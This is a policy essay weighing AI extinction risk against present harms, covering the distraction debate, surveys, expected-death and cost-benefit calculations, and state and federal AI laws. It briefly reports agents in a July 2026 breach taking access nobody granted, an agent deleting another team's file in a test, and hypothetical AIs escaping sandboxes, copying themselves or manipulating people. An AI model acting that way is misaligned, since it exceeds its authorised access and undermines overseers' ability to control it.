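The evidence from schools partly supports Eisikovits, though nobody has shown a general decline in adults' judgement. Events have since weakened his reasons for dismissing a catastrophe. He wrote that AI could not work out the intermediate goals a destructive plan would need and had no independent access to important infrastructure. In July 2026, AI agents spent days planning and took access that nobody had given them. Eisikovits also contrasted AI with COVID-19, which killed almost 7 million people, and with the atomic bombs that probably killed more than 200,000 in 1945. But deaths so far are a poor guide to how dangerous a new technology could become, since nuclear weapons had killed nobody before 1945. Losing skills could also make a catastrophe more likely, because people who can't check an AI's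 work are less likely to notice that it is working against them.

### The distraction argument

Commentators who put present harms first most often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called such talk a "ghost story" that hijacks attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that it diverts money and lawmakers' time. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

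Richards and colleagues explain how the distraction might work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money, and people take cues from one another about what deserves notice. Measures against the two kinds of risk can also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous one from spreading, but it could make AI systems harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few companies monopolise the market.

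In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. It follows that talk of existential risk distracts from that harm, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

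Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Concern about one danger of a technology can also increase concern about others. Swoboda and colleagues grant that there may be some trade-off. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make developers clean their training data, but that might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

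Even if talk of extinction distracts from present harms, it doesn't follow that AI couldn't kill everyone or that people should talk about extinction less, though both claims are often added. A warning can be distracting and also true. Whether people should talk about extinction less depends on how much attention the risk deserves. Someone who puts the risk at 10% will think the attention justified, while someone who puts it at one in a million will think it wasted even if it takes nothing away from other AI problems. For this reason, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, concluded that the two camps would do better to argue about the size of the risks. If they agreed on that, the dispute about distraction would mostly disappear.

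### Evidence on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings distract people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

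Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, could be chance |
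| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction without consistently making them less worried about anything else. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction argument. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

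This is good evidence about how a few headlines affect individuals in a single sitting, but much weaker evidence about parliaments and funding bodies. A participant could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them, but a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

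Grunewald looked at institutions in 2023, some months after extinction became a prominent topic. He considered five kinds of evidence:

- President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Against this, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit concerned subjects related to existential risk.
- Google searches for prominent critics of present harms, and for their organisations, held steady or rose. In a statistical model, more interest in existential risk went with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, but most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero.
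- Those critics gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept funding organisations that work on present harms, and ten American philanthropies promised such work more than $200 million.
- In environmental policy, rich countries took up climate change after getting air pollution under control, so concern about the long-term problem doesn't seem to have displaced the immediate one. Grunewald thought this comparison could be read either way.

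Grunewald called each kind of evidence weak. Nobody can observe what 2023 would have been like without the extinction warnings. ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything about AI, so the critics might have gained even more followers and money without the warnings. Foundations also take months to award grants, and his data end too early to show a slow change in priorities. Grunewald says he is closer to the people who worry about existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on his findings, and one member of their group works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

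Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers another small test of the distraction claim. It found at the end of September 2026 that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure had hardly changed since March, although Jacob Coxon's warning had reached an enormous audience in between. So there is no sign that the warning greatly distracted the public, but it could still have distracted lawmakers or funders to a lesser degree.

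### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the extinction warnings, sees them as a diversion by people who have themselves invested heavily in AI. She finds it hard to trust anyone who promoted the technology and then began calling it dangerous. The *Nature* editorial likewise argued that doomsday talk helps companies by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation. Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful, which may appeal to investors.

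Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. They point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Telling the public that your product might kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be odd for a company that wanted such warnings to spread.

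People with a stake in AI companies are also on both sides of the dispute. Nick Clegg dismissed speculation about future AI while he was president of global affairs at Meta, which was developing its own models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. If a stake in the industry is a reason to dismiss warnings about extinction, it is also a reason to dismiss their reassurances. Such a stake is a good reason to distrust unsupported claims, but it doesn't show that an argument is wrong.

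A weaker version of the charge is harder to answer. A company could sincerely fear extinction and still favour rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Swoboda and colleagues don't rule this out in their replies, so lawmakers have reason to ask who would gain from each proposal, whatever they think of the risk.

### The reactions of September 2026

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, doesn't think profit explains what the companies are doing. His essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), published the day after Coxon resigned, suggests that their leaders believe superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but he expects serious harm from a narrow class of them. These agents have four properties:

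- They have tools and information for hacking.
- The language model behind them no longer refuses dangerous requests.
- Little or nothing limits which of the model's suggestions they carry out.
- They run for long periods, sometimes days, without supervision and never give up.

Newport contrasts them with ordinary coding agents, where OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records and found no serious incidents. He therefore wants the companies to stop developing the dangerous class, and he thinks they would lose almost no revenue by doing so.

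His description fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face very well, and it gives lawmakers a much clearer target than "superintelligence". But companies do have commercial reasons to want agents that work alone for days, because they hope to use them to automate long projects, including their own research. A complete ban would also stop developers from removing a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it is, which was the purpose of OpenAI's test. Milder misconduct also occurs outside this class. The agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file was only trying to free up storage space.

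Nathan Lambert considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but thinks people should debate disasters such as AI-assisted biological attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure. He fears that extinction warnings discredit these more moderate concerns, because people who want faster progress can dismiss every call for safety as the delusion of "doomers". Nobody seems to have tested whether the warnings have this effect. His concern differs from the argument that they distract people, since people could pay AI risk more attention than ever and still take it less seriously.

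Lambert wants AI companies to reveal more about their models so that outside scientists can study them, and he wants companies punished if they break the law, even by accident. The case for those measures doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. But his division between the disasters he mentions and the extinction he dismisses leaves out the death of most people, which is far worse than those disasters but short of extinction. Doubts about whether AI could hunt down the last survivors are no reason to ignore the risk of an attack that kills billions.

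### Present and extreme risks on one scale

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, thinks the two camps are worried about different points on the same scale. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025), which he wrote in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, starts with harms that are already happening, such as students relying too much on chatbots. In his account, more capable models bring mass surveillance and then mass unemployment. Even more capable models could help one person make a biological weapon, or could take the energy and land that people need to live.

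In each of these harms, AI cheaply does work that used to require people, who are expensive and sometimes refuse. Suppose a criminal spends $200 worth of time researching each recipient of a tailored scam email, and one recipient in 100 sends $5,000. The criminal loses $150 per email on average. If a model does the research for $1, the criminal makes $49 per email on average and can target millions of people. Likewise, a government that uses AI to watch its citizens needs fewer officials who might object or tell a journalist.

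Carlini expects the lesser harms to come first and considers them more likely, so he recommends starting with them. He adds that they are easier to believe in and that laws against them could later be extended to the extreme harms. His own experience also led him to take future models seriously. In 2019 he went to a dinner at OpenAI to argue that its caution about GPT-2, an early language model, was unreasonable. He was right that GPT-2 was harmless, but only because it was incompetent, and he now thinks the people worried about its successors had the better argument.

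He names two ways his advice could fail. If AI went from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to learn from the lesser harms. Or the lesser harms might come early enough, but people might get used to them. Some remedies for lesser harms also don't address catastrophic ones. Independent audits and better computer security could help with both, but a filter for scam emails won't make a superintelligence share human aims.

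Richards and colleagues are more confident that there will be time to act. AI still depends on human workers, so it would have to pass visible "checkpoints", such as a fully automated economy, before it could do without them. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might manipulate people into letting it past the later checkpoints. The earlier ones are more promising, especially the decision whether to build it. But people can recognize a checkpoint and still not stop. OpenAI, for example, had several warnings before the July breach and still resumed its tests.

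Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that AI endangers humanity only through human failings, such as carelessness or malice. If so, guarding against those failings would prevent extinction too, and hardly anyone would need to study AI takeovers. They object that people can do both. And if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, advice to prevent human failings isn't useful until someone specifies which ones matter. Finding that out may require studying how a takeover could happen.

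### What AI researchers worry about most

Researchers at University College London asked people who work on AI, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,718 answers from June and July 2024 into about 50 categories, none of which dominated.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
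|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Keeping AI aligned and under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the 3.4% and conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. But the table splits worries about losing control of advanced AI across four categories. Together these total at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category. Worries about how people use AI, added up in the same way, total nearly 25%. Researchers were therefore clearly more concerned about how people use AI than about rogue AI, but the gap is smaller than the 3.4% implies.

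The survey also measures something different from the AI Impacts surveys, in which the median researcher gave extinction or severe disempowerment a 5% or 10% chance. Someone can accept that estimate and still worry most about misinformation, which is almost certain to occur. Scientific American reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey because he thought many questions assumed a "doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies that it also asked half the participants about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality. An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but people tend to answer it with whatever they have recently been reading about.

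The London survey's analysis covered only about 4% of the researchers invited, and more than three-quarters of those included worked at universities or research organisations, so it is weak evidence of what staff at leading AI companies think. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5%, compared with 1% of other researchers). Two years of rapid progress since the survey may have changed the ranking.

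Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts to choose three worries for the years up to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. Instead, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose the concentration of power, and 22.1% chose disinformation and influence. Assuming sensible precautions, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and inequality and unemployment an 11% chance. Those figures fit Carlini's single scale better than a division into present and future risks, though "catastrophe" here can mean financial losses as well as deaths.

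### What the public worries about

Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI itself. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents harming it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking from a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, although most worried about both.

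Many people nevertheless take extinction seriously. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Both polls came within weeks of Coxon's resignation, so they may reflect a temporary peak in worry. But some of the rise since 2023 is probably lasting, at least on the left. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

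None of these questions required people to choose between extinction and harms such as lost jobs or biased decisions, so the answers don't show which the public would put first. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and such standards could address both.

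## How to compare a small chance of mass death with harm that is certain

One way to weigh an unlikely disaster is to calculate its expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $100. The same calculation can give an expected number of deaths.

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the 8.3 billion people alive would cause 830 million deaths. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 0.08% chance that AI causes a catastrophe of at least that size by 2030, which comes to about 660,000 expected deaths. If progress is rapid, the median for 2050 is 5%, or about 41 million expected deaths. The two forecasts also have different dates, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of faster progress alone.

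| Deadline | Slow progress | Expected deaths | Rapid progress | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 660,000 | 1% | 8 million |
| 2050 | 1% | 8 million | 5% | 41 million |
| 2100 | 2% | 17 million | 10% | 83 million |

If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and would kill one in ten people, a person's chance of dying in it is 1 in 200. Road crashes kill about 41,000 Americans a year, so an American's chance of dying in one between now and 2050 is about 1 in 330.

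Like Greenblatt's death tolls, the 41 million is a rough average over very different outcomes. A catastrophe counts only if it kills at least a tenth of humanity, and if such catastrophes killed 30% of people on average, the expected loss would be about 125 million. Using the experts' median estimate instead of their average can also lower the figure. If five experts say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, their median is 5% but their average is about 15%, which would triple the expected deaths. Both points suggest that the table's figures are too low, but the probabilities are personal judgements and could be far too high.

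Expected deaths also leave out whether humanity survives, which many people care about. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that his own model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each gives an individual the same chance of dying, but only the first could end humanity.

### Harms that have no death toll

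Governments already use money to value small changes in the risk of death, so it seems the obvious common unit. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used this figure for 2021 and calls it the value of a statistical life. The writers and editors in the Upwork study each lost around $10 a month after ChatGPT's release. If 100,000 writers lost that much, the total would be $12 million a year, about the value of one statistical life.

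That arithmetic is correct but not very informative. Ten dollars matters more to a freelancer in Bangladesh than to one in Boston. Clients saved some of what the writers lost, so an economist adding up gains and losses might find no net loss, even though the writers are worse off. Lost learning is even harder to price. An economist could estimate how much less a pupil with lower exam scores will earn, but nobody knows yet whether the pupil will catch up, and wages are a poor measure of how well someone understands the French Revolution. A reader who gets a blander or less accurate article pays nothing extra and may never notice.

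Harm from cybercrime is easier to measure in dollars. The losses Americans reported to the FBI totaled nearly $21 billion in 2025. The panel's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, so faster progress, which raises the risk of catastrophe, would also make this present harm worse.

The ranking depends on whether people compare harms by the number of people affected, by severity or by fairness. If 200 million pupils each learn a little less, they outnumber the expected deaths in any row of the table. Someone who ranks harms by severity will put death first, perhaps even a 1-in-200 chance of it. Someone who cares most about fairness may look at who bears the harm. In Maryland's trial of an AI tutor, the estimated drop in grades was largest among students whose parents had not been to university. But a catastrophe would also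 be unfair, since it would kill people who had gained nothing from AI and had no say in building it.

People won't all agree on how to weigh deaths against exam scores, but a government can decide whether a particular precaution is worth its price without that agreement.

### The case for spending a lot

Some philosophers argue for preventing extinction because extinction would deprive an enormous number of future people of life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. They instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and count only American lives.

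They count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least 5 billion people, which is most of humanity and a higher threshold than the panel's. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. That gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in one this decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

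They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, keeping AI out of nuclear command, and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit as follows:

- A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, because at least five in nine people would die in the catastrophe.
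- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

The package therefore passes even on cautious assumptions, and Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. The result depends on the size of the cut, which they assume rather than measure. The package breaks even at a cut of about 0.08 points if we count only Americans alive today. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total, so the result is mainly an argument for pandemic defences. But the AI part would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

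In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates much larger sums for AI alone. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

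In the main case of Jones's model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, letting the risk vary from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs, but zero in 33%, because in those runs the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

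The panel's forecasts fall on both sides of that line. A 5% chance that a tenth of people die gives each person a 0.5% risk of dying. For a risk of that size within ten years, Jones calculates that spending should be 8.3% of output a year, though the figure would probably be lower if the danger were spread over the period to 2050. The slow forecast for 2030 gives each person a risk of 0.008%, and his main case implies spending nothing even at 0.1%. A few cheap and unusually effective projects could still be worthwhile, because his formula doesn't account for the possibility that the first dollars achieve much more than the next ones.

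One per cent of American output is about $280 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's AI budget is at most $1 billion a year. They estimated the cost of particular projects, whereas Jones asked how much would be worth spending if additional spending kept reducing the risk. Together, the two results make a good case for spending billions, but a much weaker case for spending hundreds of billions before anyone has shown what that money would achieve.

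### Inflated benefits and invented probabilities

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that many calculations greatly overstate the value of reducing this risk. Bostrom, for example, claims that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, because the Earth could support 10 million billion future lives. Thorstad replies that this calculation applies the reduction to the total risk over the next billion years. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. People today can lower the risk in this century, but they have little influence over it a thousand centuries from now.

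The other two mistakes Thorstad identifies are ignoring the remaining dangers and ignoring changes in population. If humanity escapes one disaster but still faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, preventing that disaster saves far fewer future lives. In one model of a biosecurity programme, correcting for this raises the cost of saving a year of life from $18–$50 to $7,100–$20,000.

These objections are strong against arguments that rest on the distant future, but they barely affect those of Shulman and Thornley or of Jones, who consider risk over a decade or two and base their results on people already alive. Thorstad also compares such programmes with the best spending on global health, and that comparison is less favourable to them. If the $400 billion package lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. If it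 lowered the risk by 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000. Thorstad cites an estimate that bed nets can save a life from malaria for $5,000. Malaria programmes couldn't absorb $400 billion at that price, but a donor with a few thousand dollars might reasonably fund bed nets first.

Thorstad mentions other critics, philosophers who object to staking much on very unlikely outcomes or on gambles whose odds nobody knows. A 1-in-200 risk of death isn't tiny, and people insure against smaller risks, but the chance that any given programme prevents the disaster can be tiny. On Shulman and Thornley's minimum assumption, their package would have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe during the decade. A safer road design saves a fairly predictable number of drivers every year, so a cautious person could prefer it even if both saved the same number of lives on average.

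One way to meet this objection is to choose precautions that are worth taking even if the catastrophe never happens. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost. Such pandemics have already happened. Break-even figures also help when the probabilities are invented, because a minister who can't say whether the risk is 1% or 10% may still be confident that a programme has a better than 1-in-50,000 chance of working.

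It is harder to show that spending lowers the risk at all. OpenAI's fix after the Hugging Face breach is little evidence that spending would make a superintelligence safer. Shulman and Thornley also describe a "winner's curse", in which the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release a dangerous system. Safety research at careful companies won't help if a careless one ignores it, which is a reason to put some of the effort into rules that apply to every company.

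### The lives that delay would cost

Precautions that slow AI could also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and they live another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a risk of disaster *x*, building it raises life expectancy if:

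(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97%. But if success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 33%, so the 97% figure comes mostly from the assumption about ageing.

Delaying AGI may be better than building it immediately or never building it. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under Bostrom's formula, with no discounting of the future, people should go ahead at once if the risk is 10%, wait about eight months if it is 20%, and wait just over nine years if it is 50%. In the last two cases, they wait until the risk has fallen to about 19%, when the expected loss from another year of ordinary deaths equals the expected gain from another year of safety work. In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly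 towards AGI, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones calculated the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. He also found that longer lives justify much more risk than higher incomes do.

| How doubling a person's income changes the value of an extra dollar | Faster growth only | Unlimited income at once | Faster growth and half the death rate |
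|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by about half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Falls by three-quarters | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Falls by seven-eighths | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Halving the death rate justifies a larger risk because it gives people more years of life, which extinction would take away.

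Bostrom's argument is a serious reply to anyone who thinks delay does no harm. About 62 million people die in an ordinary year, more than the 41 million expected deaths from AI by 2050. But a year's delay would cause 62 million deaths only if superintelligence could save everyone as soon as it existed, and new treatments would still need trials and factories. Bostrom also accepts that a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years. He leaves future generations out of the analysis and says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Taking the risk would also suit a dying patient better than a healthy ten-year-old, who has far more life to lose.

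The harm from delay that Bostrom describes comes much more from long bans than from other precautions. Testing a model for a month, or hiring more safety researchers, need not delay a cure for cancer by years.

### Where the two concerns compete

Public money for AI safety comes out of the whole budget, so it needn't come from schools or from support for displaced writers. Safety work competes more directly with work on present harms inside a foundation or agency with a fixed budget for AI. Skilled staff are probably scarcer than money. An evaluator who spends a month testing whether a model can help make a virus can't spend that month measuring what pupils learn from it, though many people who could run a classroom trial have no training in computer security.

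American states have passed laws on both concerns in 2026. Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July that makes large developers report risks from their models, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). California and New York already had laws on the most advanced models, and both have since added protections for children who use chatbots. New York's governor signed its child-protection law in October, according to Atkins's *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (2026). Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* counts more than two dozen child-safety bills on social media and AI passed by state legislatures this year. This is evidence against a severe shortage of legislative time in those states, but it doesn't show which other bills their lawmakers dropped, and Congress may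 have less time.

### Measures that serve both

California's new chatbot law, known as Adam's Law, addresses a present harm. Before companies release a companion chatbot that children can use, they must assess the risks and document how they will reduce them, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The law also requires independent audits and exposes companies that break it to civil liability. Regulators could use the same methods for models that might help with weapons or escape control, but they would need different tests, because checking how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager doesn't show whether an agent will break out of a sandbox. The law also does little for learning, because it leaves out certain educational chatbots. Maryland set a better example for schools when it decided to try out its AI tutor before a wider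 release.

Incident reporting covers both concerns more directly. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all include it, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes the bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in Congress in July, which would require developers to report incidents, publish information and accept independent evaluation. If OpenAI had been obliged to report its early warnings about the Hugging Face agents, an outsider might have asked why the tests were resuming. The panel's forecasters thought AI was most likely to cause its first major disaster through errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, and reports of smaller failures could help people prevent both. But a duty to report serious security incidents won't reveal that pupils are learning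 less unless lawmakers also ask for evidence of that.

Liability makes companies pay for the damage they do, which gives them a reason to prevent ordinary harm. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. At $10 million a life, 830 million deaths would come to more than $8,000 trillion, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Lawmakers could partly correct this by making developers liable for near misses or requiring them to carry insurance, but companies may resist. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California's law on advanced models lost its liability provisions in 2025 after lobbying by the technology industry.

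Limits on unsupervised agents would reduce the risk of another Hugging Face breach and of lesser damage, like the deletion of another team's file in Gray Swan's test. They could also slow the automation of AI research. But people would have to supervise work they had hoped to hand over. The AI Kill Switch Act, the other federal bill from July, is narrower and would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. That could stop an agent that is doing damage, but only if someone notices in time. It would offer little protection against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

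Some measures address only one concern. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence could greatly reduce the risk of a takeover if other countries joined it, but it would also delay any cures superintelligence might produce. It wouldn't bring back translators' clients, because existing models can already translate. Supervised exams make marks more trustworthy but don't reduce the risk from superintelligence.
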